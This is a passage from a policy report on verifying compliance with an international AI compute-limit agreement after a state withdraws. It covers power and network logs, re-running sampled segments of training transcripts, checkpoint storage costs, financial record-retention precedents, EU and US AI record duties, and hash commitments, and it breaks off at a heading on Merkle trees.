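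Operators can also disguise the pattern. Scher and Thiergart think a state could make training resemble ordinary use of a finished model by accepting, say, a 20% loss of speed, which would matter little to a government determined to cheat. Readings are stronger evidence if an inspector once watched an approved job, saw its code and recorded its power use as a baseline for comparison with later readings. A retention duty should cover these baselines, because old power data are much harder to interpret without them.

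*Network traffic* is better for distinguishing training from serving customers, but taps may capture only part of it. According to Baker and colleagues, the fastest links between chips often run through hardware that manufacturers would have to redesign to allow tapping. Encrypted traffic is also of little use without the keys.

Scher and Thiergart propose a physical restriction that would make the logs simpler. The operator would divide its chips into small groups, perhaps 128 each, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The groups could serve text to customers but could not efficiently train a model together. Records of the cabling, with camera footage to show that nobody changed it, would be good evidence that the operator had not trained a model across the whole site, but they would not rule out a slow run inside one group. At 40% utilization, 128 H100s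 would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months. With a limit this low, the groups would have to be smaller, or the verifier would still need logs from within each group.

### What an operator can safely delete

Storage costs are rarely a good reason to delete usage logs or reduce them to monthly averages. The 10,000-chip site has 1,250 servers. One power reading per server per minute comes to 657 million readings a year. At 16 bytes each, they would take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

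Privacy is a better reason, because customers' prompts and the model's answers can be as sensitive as training data. A verifier needs only enough of them to confirm that the customer work took place. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators might keep such data for only a few days if checks find no discrepancy, or that customers could store their own. Another of their options is to keep a small sample. The operator would first give the verifier a *hash* of each item, a short fingerprint calculated from its content. The verifier would then choose at random which items the operator must save. An operator that knew the selection in advance could process those items honestly and fake the rest.

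Keeping records for only a few days makes sense if someone is checking all the time, but it is dangerous if the first suspicion may come a year after exit. A safer rule would let the operator delete customer data only after the verifier has checked the period it covers and the operator has set aside a sample. The operator should keep the job schedule, power readings and traffic totals in full, since they reveal much less about customers and nobody can reconstruct them later.

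Deleting training code calls for more caution. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier could re-examine saved code once methods for detecting disguised code improve. A developer whose code passed inspection could still be caught later, and that risk might deter some violations. Deleting the code after it first passes would remove the risk.

Some records have little value as evidence but are needed to interpret the others. The verifier needs to know which serial number was in which server, which meter measured that server and when someone last calibrated it. It also needs the software that reads the log files, or a full description of their format. Scher and colleagues note that START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty on strategic arms, similarly required each side to supply playback equipment and formatting information along with the data from its missile tests. The operator must also preserve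 the keys to any encrypted files.

The operator should also keep clock records, which are easy to overlook. These include each system's time zone, its synchronization log and every manual correction. Suppose the job schedule uses Beijing time and the power meters use Coordinated Universal Time, which is eight hours behind. If nobody recorded the difference, a job that occupied the whole site would seem to have 80,000 chip-hours of power use before it started and 80,000 chip-hours of declared work after the power use stopped. This would make an honest operator look guilty. Missing clock records could also let a dishonest operator blame a real gap on its clocks.

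To make a training run repeatable, the developer also has to preserve the software versions, the type of chip, the numerical precision, the order and grouping of the training data, and the *random seeds*, the starting values a program uses to generate its random choices. Even the order in which chips add numbers can change the result slightly, because computers round as they go. These records take up almost no space compared with the model, but without them, a mismatch between the original run and the repeat may prove nothing.

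## Checking a past training run from its records

If a developer has kept its code, data, settings and checkpoints, the verifier can re-run parts of the training and see whether they lead to the same model. A set of records complete enough for this is a *training transcript*. Repeating the whole run would be the most thorough test, but it would take as much compute as the original training, so the verifier repeats a random sample of its parts.

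### How a re-run works

Checkpoints divide a run into segments. If the developer saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), each segment covers the 1,000 steps between one checkpoint and the next. A verifier can repeat any segment on its own, provided it has the checkpoint from the segment's start, the data and the settings. The check goes as follows:

1. The developer hands over the transcript. If the files are secret, it can hand over hashes first and bring the files into a secure facility later, where the verifier confirms that they match. The verifier also confirms that the last checkpoint is the model in question.
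2. The verifier checks that the recorded random seed really produces the starting weights. If it doesn't, the run may have begun from a model that someone had already trained.
3. The verifier draws segments at random. It does this only after the developer has handed over the transcript or the hashes, so the developer can't know in advance which segments will matter.
4. Machines that both sides trust load the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment and run the recorded code on the recorded data, in the recorded order.
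5. The verifier compares the weights at the end of the re-run with the next checkpoint in the transcript.

The two sets of weights will rarely be identical, even if the developer is honest, because the order of additions, and with it the rounding, varies from run to run. The verifier therefore needs a tolerance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the mismatch relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

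error = distance between the two end points ÷ average distance moved in the original and the re-run

If the weights moved 50 units in both the original run and the replay, and the end points are 1 unit apart, the error is 2%. Whether 2% is acceptable depends on how much honest repeats differ, which someone has to measure first. In *OVIG* (2026), a design for checking paid training services, a committee replays randomly chosen parts of the run, and the provider earns its fee only if the error in every part is within a limit based on such measurements. The limit has to be loose enough to pass honest developers but tight enough to catch false segments. Long segments need a looser limit because small differences build up.

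### The first designs and experiments

The method began as a way to settle who owned a model. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed that the owner could prove its claim by producing a transcript of the training run, and that a checker could re-run a few segments of it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) adapted the idea to international agreements and concluded that the treaty version was harder. A state that has broken a treaty knows exactly how the real run went and might be willing to use twice the computing to hide it, whereas someone who has stolen a model doesn't know how the owner trained it and has little reason to fake a transcript if faking takes more computing than training. Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem.

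Shavit also described the trusted machines as a small cluster, cut off from outside networks, that could re-run the developer's files without the verifier seeing them. The verifier would learn only whether the files matched their hashes and passed the tests. The verifier would have an advantage because the developer must settle on a transcript before knowing what the tests will be. Verifiers could keep some tests secret, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) doesn't disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

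Choi and colleagues then tested several checks on real language models. They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint of its parameters (weights) every 1,000. They found that a model is unusually good at predicting data it has just trained on, and that this advantage fades as training continues. A verifier can therefore test whether each checkpoint fits the data that the developer claims to have used just before it, by running the model on a small sample of that data. Choi and colleagues estimated that, with a 1% sample, their new tests would take 1.3% of the compute used for the original training, which is little enough to check every segment. The effect also appeared in the Pythia research models. It was clearer in the model with a billion parameters than in the smallest one, and it seemed weaker near the end of training.

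This memorization test can't detect data the verifier has never seen. When Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment, the test showed nothing unusual. Re-running the segment did expose the addition, even when the extra data came to only 5% and was from a different source. The weights had also moved unusually far in that segment, so a verifier would have known which segment to re-run. A verifier could sensibly run the tests that need little compute on every segment, then re-run any segments that look odd, along with a random sample.

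The tests do not detect very small additions. Choi and colleagues derive the order of the training data from the data itself, which makes it hard to substitute another dataset afterwards. That part of the method fails for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the data doesn't exist until the model produces it. This is a bigger gap now than in 2023, because developers rely on reinforcement learning for much of what their best models can do. A retention duty should at least cover the attempts and their scores, so that a verifier can re-run the resulting adjustments to the model.

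A transcript that passes is good evidence but not proof, because forged transcripts are a known weakness. Researchers defeated the original ownership scheme within about a year. Choi and colleagues could answer the attacks published by then, but they call their tests an opening proposal and do not claim that they are provably robust. Baker and colleagues still list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-runs as an unsolved problem.

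### Storage and sampling for a run near the limit

Suppose a developer in the departing state had approval to train a model with 40 billion parameters on 4 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The run uses just under the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the MIRI draft. At 40% utilization, it takes about 673,000 H100-hours and costs about $1.35 million at $2 per H100-hour.

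A full checkpoint needs about 14 bytes per parameter. The weight takes 2 bytes, a more precise copy of it takes 4, and the two running averages that a common type of optimizer keeps take 8. One checkpoint is therefore 0.56 terabytes (TB), and 1,000 take 560 TB. The training data would add only about 16 TB if the developer stored each token as a 4-byte number.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) estimates that storing 81 TB of weights would add less than 0.1% to the cost of a $100 million run, or less than about $1,200 per terabyte. At that rate, storing 560 TB would cost up to about $690,000. The real cost should be well below this rough ceiling, because the estimate is for fast storage attached to a working cluster, and an archive can use slower disks or tape. But the ceiling is about half of what the training itself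 cost, so a developer could reasonably object to keeping every checkpoint.

If the training run is divided into 1,000 segments, each takes about 40 minutes to re-run on 1,000 H100s. The table shows what the verifier can expect to find for a given amount of re-running if 10 of the segments are false and it never picks the same one twice.

| Segments re-run | Time on 1,000 H100s | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Chance of drawing at least one false segment |
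|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 hours | $67,000 | 40% |
| 100 | 2.8 days | $135,000 | 65% |
| 300 | 8.4 days | $404,000 | 97% |

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, give a simple formula for planning such a check. If a share *s* of the segments is false and the verifier makes *k* draws, the chance of drawing a false segment is at least 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. For 300 draws the formula gives 95%, slightly below the figure in the table because it allows for repeated draws. Their experiments roughly matched the formula, though on models with only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. They also found that re-running could tell wholly fabricated runs from honest ones, but none of their statistical tests could.

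How many segments to re-run depends on how much a developer would have to falsify. Ten false segments are 1% of this run. If the developer hid as much extra training in each as it declared, the total would be 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP, still within the limit. To exceed the limit, the developer would have to hide about 42 segments' worth of extra training. If it spread that training over 42 segments, re-running 50 segments would catch at least one false segment about 89% of the time. Putting the extra training into fewer segments would tend to make those segments stand out, as in the experiments of Choi and colleagues.

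A false segment matters more at the start of the run, where even one could hide a serious violation. If this run began from a model that predates the agreement, it was almost ten times over the draft's lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. The verifier should always check the starting weights and re-run the first segment.

A developer could save money by keeping only every tenth checkpoint. That would reduce the archive to 56 TB, but each segment would then take nearly seven hours to re-run, and rounding differences would build up for longer. Keeping fewer checkpoints could also make violations harder to find. If the ten false segments all fell within one of the longer segments, re-running five of the 100 would give a 5% chance of catching them. With the full archive, the same amount of computing would give a 40% chance.

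Nguyen and colleagues instead save space by having the verifier draw its sample during training, so that the developer can delete all the other segments. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests. The method works well if the verifier is satisfied with its first check. But if an engineer reports a violation a year after exit, the verifier can't draw a new sample, because only the segments it has already examined remain. An agreement that allows this kind of deletion should require the developer to keep at least some widely spaced checkpoints from the whole run.

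### What is feasible in 2026

The trusted machines are a serious obstacle. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and say states would have to start developing it early. They are more hopeful about inspections, because physical access to a data center can often make up for missing technology. But the verifier may have no access after the state leaves, so a check that relies on inspectors should take place before then.

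In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya suggests that each side bring its own computers into a sealed facility and re-run the same files. Nothing would leave the facility unless the results agreed. Instead of chips, both sides would need to trust only simple optical components, such as fiber splitters, which either can inspect. The design suits old records fairly well, because the verifier can ask for a random sample at any later date if the files still exist. But Cankaya puts the facility inside the inspected party's data center. To be usable after a state leaves the agreement, it would have to be somewhere that state couldn't close it.

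Re-runs can also be done during training, so that the verifier needs less computing later. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system that repeats 1% of the steps as training proceeds and writes the results into a signed record. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In their main tests, it slowed training by at most 19% and detected nearly every change to the training data that was large enough to matter. Such a record would be very useful after exit, since a verifier could check it without rebuilding the original cluster. However, part of the system is disguised software on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge what that software does. This assumption is reasonable for a research leaderboard, the system's intended use, but a government with skilled hackers might well defeat the system.

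Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to replace that trust with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data that went into it. They estimate that a working version for large models is about three years away and would add roughly 2–10% to the cost of training. The proof would be about 200 kilobytes, so other members could easily store copies before a state left. The three-year estimate looks optimistic because the plan depends on solving 13 open problems. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody has yet produced such a proof for backpropagation, the central calculation in training, even in a model with a million parameters. Their design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many leading models do.

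In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates cryptographic proof of training as "requires R&D", a category for plausible ideas with no working prototype. Liu and Sharma published their system five months later, so the rating is slightly out of date for cooperative developers. It still seems about right for hostile states. An agreement signed now would have to rely on ordinary re-runs of training, using stored checkpoints and a secure room full of chips.

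### Re-running old training

A transcript can become harder to use over time even if it survives intact. Chips wear out, and owners scrap them when better ones arrive. New versions of the software that turns training code into chip instructions may also group the additions differently. Choi and colleagues note that the verifier needs hardware that can reproduce segments of the original run, though not bit for bit, and that this may be impossible if the developer used a specialized or proprietary system. A state that trained its models on domestic chips and stopped exporting those chips would create this problem.

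It is uncertain how far an honest re-run would drift from the original after ten years and several generations of chips. Choi and colleagues ran all their experiments on four chips of one type, so the differences they measured between honest runs don't cover a change of hardware. Without better figures, the passage of time hurts honest states, whose developers might fail the test, and helps dishonest ones, whose developers could blame a real mismatch on new chips. Cankaya points out that a mismatch doesn't reveal its cause, which might be a developer's lie about the run, wrong settings in the records, or faulty equipment.

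The developer can prevent some of this before training begins, but not once the run is over. It can make a run repeat exactly on the same kind of hardware by fixing which routines the chips use and the order in which they combine results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the overhead at 1.6–8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. The overhead is still much higher for larger models whose individual layers are split across several chips. Reproducing exact results on a different chip design is harder still, but there is some progress. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that gets identical results from several types of NVIDIA chip when running finished models, partly by using more precise numbers.

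For existing runs, the verifier can record reference errors while the state is still a member by re-running perhaps 20 segments on trusted machines. A later verifier would start by re-running the same 20. If their error has risen from 0.5% to 3%, a 3% error on a newly drawn segment probably reflects the change of equipment, but a 30% error would be hard to explain that way. The verifier could also keep some of the original chips in working order, with a copy of the software. It would not need many, since 100 H100s could re-run 50 segments of the 40-billion-parameter run in about two weeks.

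The memorization test could remain useful after exact comparison of weights has stopped working, because it measures how well a checkpoint predicts certain data, and tiny rounding differences are unlikely to change the result much. It would still miss undeclared data.

Checking also gets easier over time in some ways. If chips became ten times faster, re-running 300 segments on 1,000 chips would take 20 hours instead of more than eight days. Better methods of detecting forgeries would help too, but only if the complete files survive, because there is little to analyze in a summary or certificate.

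### Runs without a transcript

Even a perfect transcript only shows that one run took place as described. In the hypothetical case, the departing state could hand over the files of a small, permitted model, and every segment could pass verification. That would not show whether the same data center was also used to train a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Shavit similarly notes that companies could publish hashes of their transcripts, but this would not prove that they hadn't trained other models. A confirmed transcript helps to rule out other runs only indirectly, as an input to compute accounting.

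Shavit proposes to close the gap with software built into the chips, which would save a fingerprint of the weights in memory at random moments. The developer would have to produce a transcript that explained each fingerprint. A secret run would leave fingerprints that no declared transcript could explain. Shavit's calculations assume one fingerprint per chip every ten days on average. At that rate, the suspected run, with 2,000 chips working for seventeen and a half days, would leave about 3,500 fingerprints, roughly two-thirds of them from after the run had passed the limit.

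Just one of those fingerprints would entitle the verifier to ask for a transcript, and a genuine transcript would reveal the violation. However, many chips already in use lack the security features that the scheme needs, and Shavit had no reliable way to exempt scientific simulations and other work that isn't AI training. Shavit would allow the fingerprints to stay on the chip or go to a server that the verifier trusts. If they were still on the chip when a state left, the state would keep them, and inspectors would have to get back into the building to read them.

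## How long to keep records: rules from finance and AI law

Repeating part of a training run or adding up chip-hours is possible only if someone has kept the files, so a retention rule needs to set how many years they must be kept and when the count starts. Financial regulators have set such periods since the 1940s, and they have faced a problem similar to a state leaving a treaty. A brokerage that shuts down still holds the files that show how it treated its customers, but it has left the business that regulators inspect.

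### Firms that leave a regulated business

In the United States, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves must keep records under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Under paragraph (g), a firm that stops trading or gives up its registration must go on preserving its existing records "for the remainder of the periods of time specified in this section" (current text in eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*). Leaving the business does not end the duty or restart the retention period. If the rule requires firms to keep a message for three years, and a firm closes when the message is two and a half years old, the firm must keep it for another six months.

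Investment advisers face a stricter rule. Under Rule 204-2(f), printed in eCFR's *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers*, an adviser must arrange to preserve its records before it stops doing business. It remains responsible for them afterwards, and it must give the SEC the exact address where they will be kept.

The advisers' rule is the better model for an AI agreement because it requires a firm to file a document while it is still registered, so a firm that intends to ignore its duties has to reveal that early. The brokers' rule adds no requirement until a firm has left, when the regulator has the least power over it. A treaty could similarly require a departing state to file a list of its archives and their addresses during the notice period. If the state filed nothing, the other members would find out while they could still send inspectors.

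How long financial firms must keep records depends on the type of record. Brokers must keep their core books, including daily lists of trades, ledgers and customer accounts, for six years. They must keep business messages, bank statements and most contracts for three years. Both sets of records must be easily accessible for the first two years. Advisers must keep most of their records for five years. Other periods range from eighteen months, for reports on unusual activity in customer accounts, to the life of the firm, for its articles of incorporation.

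The SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025) justifies the longer periods on the grounds that regulators need time for inspections and investigations, and their budgets allow them to examine each firm only periodically. There were 3,298 registered broker-dealers in August 2025. The SEC adds that without the rule, it could not determine whether a firm that chose not to preserve its records had obeyed the law. A verifier would have the same problem with a former member that had not preserved its records.

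### Unalterable storage, audit trails and a signature

Until 2023, brokers had to store electronic records in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) now also lets them use an ordinary system if it keeps a complete, time-stamped *audit trail*. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. It must also hold enough information to re-create the original record.

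An audit trail suits a company that wants to use ordinary software and expects its regulator to inspect it again. It is a much weaker safeguard against a state leaving an AI agreement, because the state under suspicion runs the system that writes the trail. With full control of the machines, it could alter both a log and the record of changes to it. Unalterable storage is better, but the state can still destroy the disks. An agreement that allows audit trails should at least require the operator to deposit proof of their contents with a third party before the state leaves.

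The rule also requires a senior executive or an unaffiliated third party, with working access to the records, to sign an undertaking to provide them if the firm fails to. An executive who signs can name up to two deputies and three technical specialists but stays responsible. Before the 2022 amendments, only a third party could sign. The requirement ensures that at least one identifiable person knows where the files are and how to open them, which is easy to neglect when a company is closing or a data center is losing its chips.

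Companies that store records for brokers must sign a separate undertaking. Cloud providers objected that, under the original wording, they could not promise to hand over records when the client controlled the system and access to it. The SEC now lets them promise instead to help as far as they can and not to obstruct. The operator of an encrypted AI archive would have the same difficulty, so someone who can decrypt the archive should sign for it.

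### Penalties for destroying records

Under section 1519 of the US federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. Under section 1520, accountants who willfully fail to keep their audit papers for listed companies face up to ten years. Congress passed both sections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the auditor of the energy company Enron shredded documents.

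Section 1519 is worth copying because it covers destruction "in relation to or contemplation of" a federal matter, so prosecutors don't have to show that an investigation was already open. A statute that punished deletion only during an investigation would have let the managers in the hypothetical case legally delete everything before the engineer spoke up. But prosecutors still have to prove intent, so Section 1519 doesn't reach the many records that are lost through carelessness.

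In June 2019, employees of J.P. Morgan Securities permanently deleted about 47 million messages from some 8,700 mailboxes. According to NYU Law's *J.P. Morgan Securities LLC*, the messages dated from January 1 to April 23, 2018, and many were business records that the firm had to keep. The required period was three years, and at least a year and a half of it remained. The TRADE's *JP Morgan to pay $4 million civil monetary penalty to SEC* reports that the employees thought the messages carried a code preventing permanent deletion. The firm's archiving vendor had confirmed this in writing, according to JD Supra, but nobody had applied the code to those messages.

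The firm told the SEC about the loss in January 2020. Investigators in at least twelve cases had requested messages that no longer existed, according to the SEC, as quoted by NBC Chicago. SEC staff ran eight of those investigations, and the firm told only one of the eight teams about the loss. The SEC's order called the effect on the investigations "unknown – and unknowable". In June 2023, the firm agreed to pay $4 million.

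The SEC could penalize the loss without knowing what the messages contained, which supports making deletion a breach in its own right under an AI agreement. The case also shows that a storage company's written assurance is poor evidence that the files are safe. A verifier should therefore ask the operator to retrieve a random selection of old records from time to time, and certainly before the exit date.

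A retention rule also fails to preserve records that never enter the archive. In an earlier case, the same firm admitted breaking the record-keeping rules and paid a much larger penalty of $125 million. It also agreed to have a consultant review how it retained messages found on employees' personal devices, according to the SEC. The equivalent in a data center is a job that someone starts without the scheduling software.

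Brokers have complained that the duty to keep messages "relating to its business as such" is too vague. In *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers*, their trade association, SIFMA, asks the SEC to clarify which messages count and to drop the undertaking required of outside storage companies. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the SEC planned to propose clarifying or removing the phrase. But *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (Choe and Patrone, 2026) describes a federal judge in Illinois who refused to find the rule unconstitutionally vague. A verifier under an AI agreement might have no judge to settle a similar dispute.

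### AI record duties in Europe and the United States

Several laws require AI developers or chip sellers to keep records, or soon will. Companies must follow these laws whether or not their government stays in a treaty, unless the government repeals them.

| Rule | What a company must keep | For how long | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical and quality-management documents for a high-risk AI system | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service | Applies from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system |
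| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Logs that a high-risk system generates automatically | At least 6 months | Same dates |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Earlier versions of the model's documentation | 10 years after the model goes on the market | In use by the companies that signed it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Information removed from published safety documents | 5 years | Applies from January 1, 2027 |
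| California's SB 53 | Information removed from published safety documents | 5 years | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| US export-control regulations | Records of exports and re-exports, including AI chips | 5 years from the latest event in the transaction | In force |

In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the third chapter of the AI Act, which include Articles 18 and 19. The new dates are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*.

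The amended Article 18 requires each member state to set conditions for keeping the documents available if a provider goes bankrupt or ceases its activity before the ten years are over (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so there could be 27 different sets of conditions. The SEC's rule for advisers is clearer because it specifies who is responsible and requires an address.

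Article 22 is a more useful model. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, and the representative must keep the technical documentation available for ten years. This gives European authorities someone they can reach even if the provider's own government is hostile. A representative that quits because it thinks the provider is breaking the law must tell the authorities immediately.

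The log rule in Article 19 would be of little use to a treaty verifier. These logs record how a finished system behaves in use, not how its developer trained it. Six months is also too short for the hypothetical case, in which the allegation comes at least a year after the run.

Training falls under a different part of the Act, which the delay doesn't affect. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document how they trained them, including the amount of computation. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, commits its signatories to keep superseded versions of this documentation for ten years. Of the rules in the table, this one comes closest to a duty to keep training-run records. But the documentation is the developer's own summary, and it doesn't include the logs or checkpoints that would let someone test it. The ten-year period also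 starts when the model goes on the market, so it would not start for a model that a government trained in secret and never marketed.

The American state laws are narrower still. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Developers of the largest models must publish safety documents. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details but must keep the redacted information for five years. California has the same duty, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states require identical transparency reports.

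The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft, so the suspected run of 3 × 10²⁴ would not be covered. The law sets no start date for the five years. Its fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, cover failures to publish or report, false statements and breaches of a developer's own safety framework. They don't cover losing the blacked-out information, so a developer that lost it might face no fine.

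Export-control records have the separate advantage of being kept by the seller. An American company that ships AI chips abroad must keep its records for five years after the export, or after any later re-export or diversion it knows of. These records would help a verifier check the chip inventory of a departing state that bought from American companies. The regulations also forbid a company from destroying a record that a government agency has requested, unless the agency agrees in writing. An AI agreement needs a similar rule, or a state could delay its response to a request until the retention period ran out.

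### When the clock should start

The choice of starting event can matter as much as the number of years. Suppose the hypothetical case has these dates:

- May 10, 2027: the data center receives its chips and files the delivery receipt.
- March 1, 2030: the state gives notice of withdrawal.
- June 3 to 20, 2030: the suspected training run takes place.
- March 1, 2031: the withdrawal takes effect.
- March 1, 2032: the engineer makes the allegation.

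With a five-year retention period, the state could delete the two most relevant records on very different days.

| Clock starts at | Delivery receipt may go after | Job log for June 20, 2030 may go after | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation of the record | May 10, 2032 | June 20, 2035 | Old records disappear while newer ones still depend on them |
| End of the training run | No duty, since the receipt belongs to no run | June 20, 2035 | A hidden run has no declared end |
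| Exit date | March 1, 2036 | March 1, 2036 | Nothing protects records before exit |

If the retention period starts when the operator creates the record, the verifier has ten weeks after the allegation to obtain the receipt. Under the SEC's three-year period for messages, the operator could have deleted the receipt in May 2030, before the run began. The verifier would then have a complete job log but no delivery document showing how many chips were in the building.

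If the retention period starts when a training run ends, the rule depends on the developer's honesty, because the developer decides what counts as a run and when it finished. This starting point seems to suit checkpoints and training data, but it does not work for chip inventories or power readings, which are not tied to any particular run.

Counting the retention period from the exit date gives every file the same deadline, and the developer can't choose that date for a single record. But if the duty to keep records began only then, a member could delete its records throughout its membership. If the treaty instead required a member to keep everything until it left, a state that stayed for twenty years would have to store twenty years of checkpoints.

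The best solution is to combine two rules. Each record would be kept for a fixed period from its creation. Once a state gave notice that it was leaving, it would also have to keep every record it still had until a fixed number of years after the exit date. This second rule has to apply from the notice, because otherwise the oldest records could expire during the notice period. Its wording should also cover records whose period had already run out but which nobody had yet deleted.

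A continuing record, such as a chip register, also needs a rule for when the retention period starts. The SEC requires advisers to keep such records for five years from the end of the fiscal year in which they made the last entry. Under the same rule, if the data center used calendar years and made its last entry in February 2031, it would have to keep the whole register, including the entry for May 2027, until the end of 2036.

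A state that stays in the agreement may delete its files sooner than a departing state, which is subject to a freeze. This difference is justified because the other members can still inspect a state that stays, even though a departing state might object that the freeze punishes it for leaving.

### How many years are enough

The retention period must at least cover the time it takes to notice a breach, obtain the records, analyze them and get a decision. In the example, the allegation comes just over 20 months after the run. If the parties then argue about access for a year, the technical work takes six months and a panel needs two years, the decision comes on September 1, 2035. A five-year period that started when the job log was created would have ended more than two months before that date. A five-year period that started on the exit date would end six months after the decision.

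These assumptions are fairly optimistic. J.P. Morgan reported its own loss of records to the SEC, a regulator with full legal powers, and the SEC's order still took almost three and a half years. The European Commission took more than four years after its formal complaint about British investment treaties to refer the case to court. If a state contested every request, the process could take longer than either of these.

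The delay before anyone notices a violation is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many stay hidden. In April 2024, Congress extended the time limit for pursuing violations of US sanctions from five years to ten, which is some evidence that legislators found five years too short. The Treasury Department then doubled its record-keeping period to match, from March 2025. The SEC's rules still have a mismatch, because the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty but a broker may delete its messages after three. Under an AI agreement, the duty to keep records should last at least as long as the right to bring a claim.

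Nuclear safeguards require records to be kept for at least five years, but inspectors normally check those records while the state is still a member. For an AI agreement, a sensible starting point would be to keep chip inventories, compute logs, compute totals and training settings for ten years from creation, and for at least seven years after exit. These files are small, and most of them remain useful as they age.

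Checkpoints need a shorter retention period because they take up much more storage. A developer might keep the full set until five years after exit, then only the starting weights and every tenth checkpoint for the rest of the ten years.

An open dispute should extend all these periods for the records it concerns. To prevent a permanent ban on deleting any records, the verifier should have to identify the ones it needs and renew its request every year, with reasons.

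### Regulators have courts

After a brokerage closes, its owners are still subject to the same law, so the SEC can sue them and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. A state that withdraws from a treaty, however, may leave the jurisdiction of every body that could enforce its duties. The people who control the files answer to the government that wants the files destroyed, and so do the prosecutors who would have to charge them for destroying the files.

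The rules for foreign branches of American brokers are a closer parallel in financial regulation. FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025), from the brokers' self-regulatory body, allows a foreign branch to keep its own records if the broker agrees to send them to its main office within 36 hours of a request and the foreign country's laws don't prevent this. An American regulator can't change those laws, but it can punish the broker at home, so a broker that wants to keep its license has a reason to send the records.

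The remaining members of an AI agreement would have similar leverage over some companies in a departing state. If a cloud provider needs foreign chips or customers, they could make access to their markets depend on keeping the records. They would have very little leverage over a military laboratory that already had its chips and sold nothing abroad, which may also be the most likely place for a secret training run.

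The signed undertaking is riskier for the signer here than under SEC rules, where an American executive who hands over records is obeying the law. An engineer who gave training logs to a foreign verifier after exit might be charged with revealing state secrets. The statute that each member passes when it joins should therefore protect people who honor an undertaking, although the state could repeal that protection. A signer who lives in another member state would be safer, provided they could open the archive without help from anyone inside the state that left.

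Domestic penalties may still deter individuals. A manager ordered to wipe the servers can't be sure the current government will stay in power, and a later government's prosecutors might bring charges under the statute if it is still in force. Managers might therefore ask for the order in writing, or keep a copy of the files to protect themselves.

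## Fixing the content of records while the state is still a member

A state that keeps its files for the full retention period can still rewrite them before anyone asks to see them. To guard against this without reading the files in advance, the verifier can collect a hash, or short fingerprint, of each record while the state is a member. It can then check the record against the hash later, perhaps years after the state leaves.

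### Hashes and commitments

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, called a *hash*, which is often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a secure function, nobody can feasibly find a file that produces a given hash, or find two different files with the same hash (a *collision*). Finding a collision in a 256-bit hash by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

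A *commitment* is a value that binds someone to a piece of information while keeping it hidden. A plain hash binds the operator to a log entry but doesn't always hide the entry, because many entries are easy to guess. If an entry for a given server and hour can only be "training" or "customer work", the verifier can hash both and see which one matches the recorded hash. The operator therefore attaches a long random number to each entry before hashing it. The retention duty has to cover these numbers too, since nobody can check an entry against its hash without its number.

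*Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) applies the method to missile silos. A state with 300 silos publishes a hashed list of the 200 it keeps empty. When a public draw selects an entry, the state opens that entry and shows the silo to satellites. The random numbers in the paper's worked example have only ten digits, which is too short for real use. With 300 silo names, there are 3 trillion possible combinations, and one modern graphics chip could hash them all in a few minutes. A 256-bit random number would be long enough.

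### A Merkle tree with four log entries

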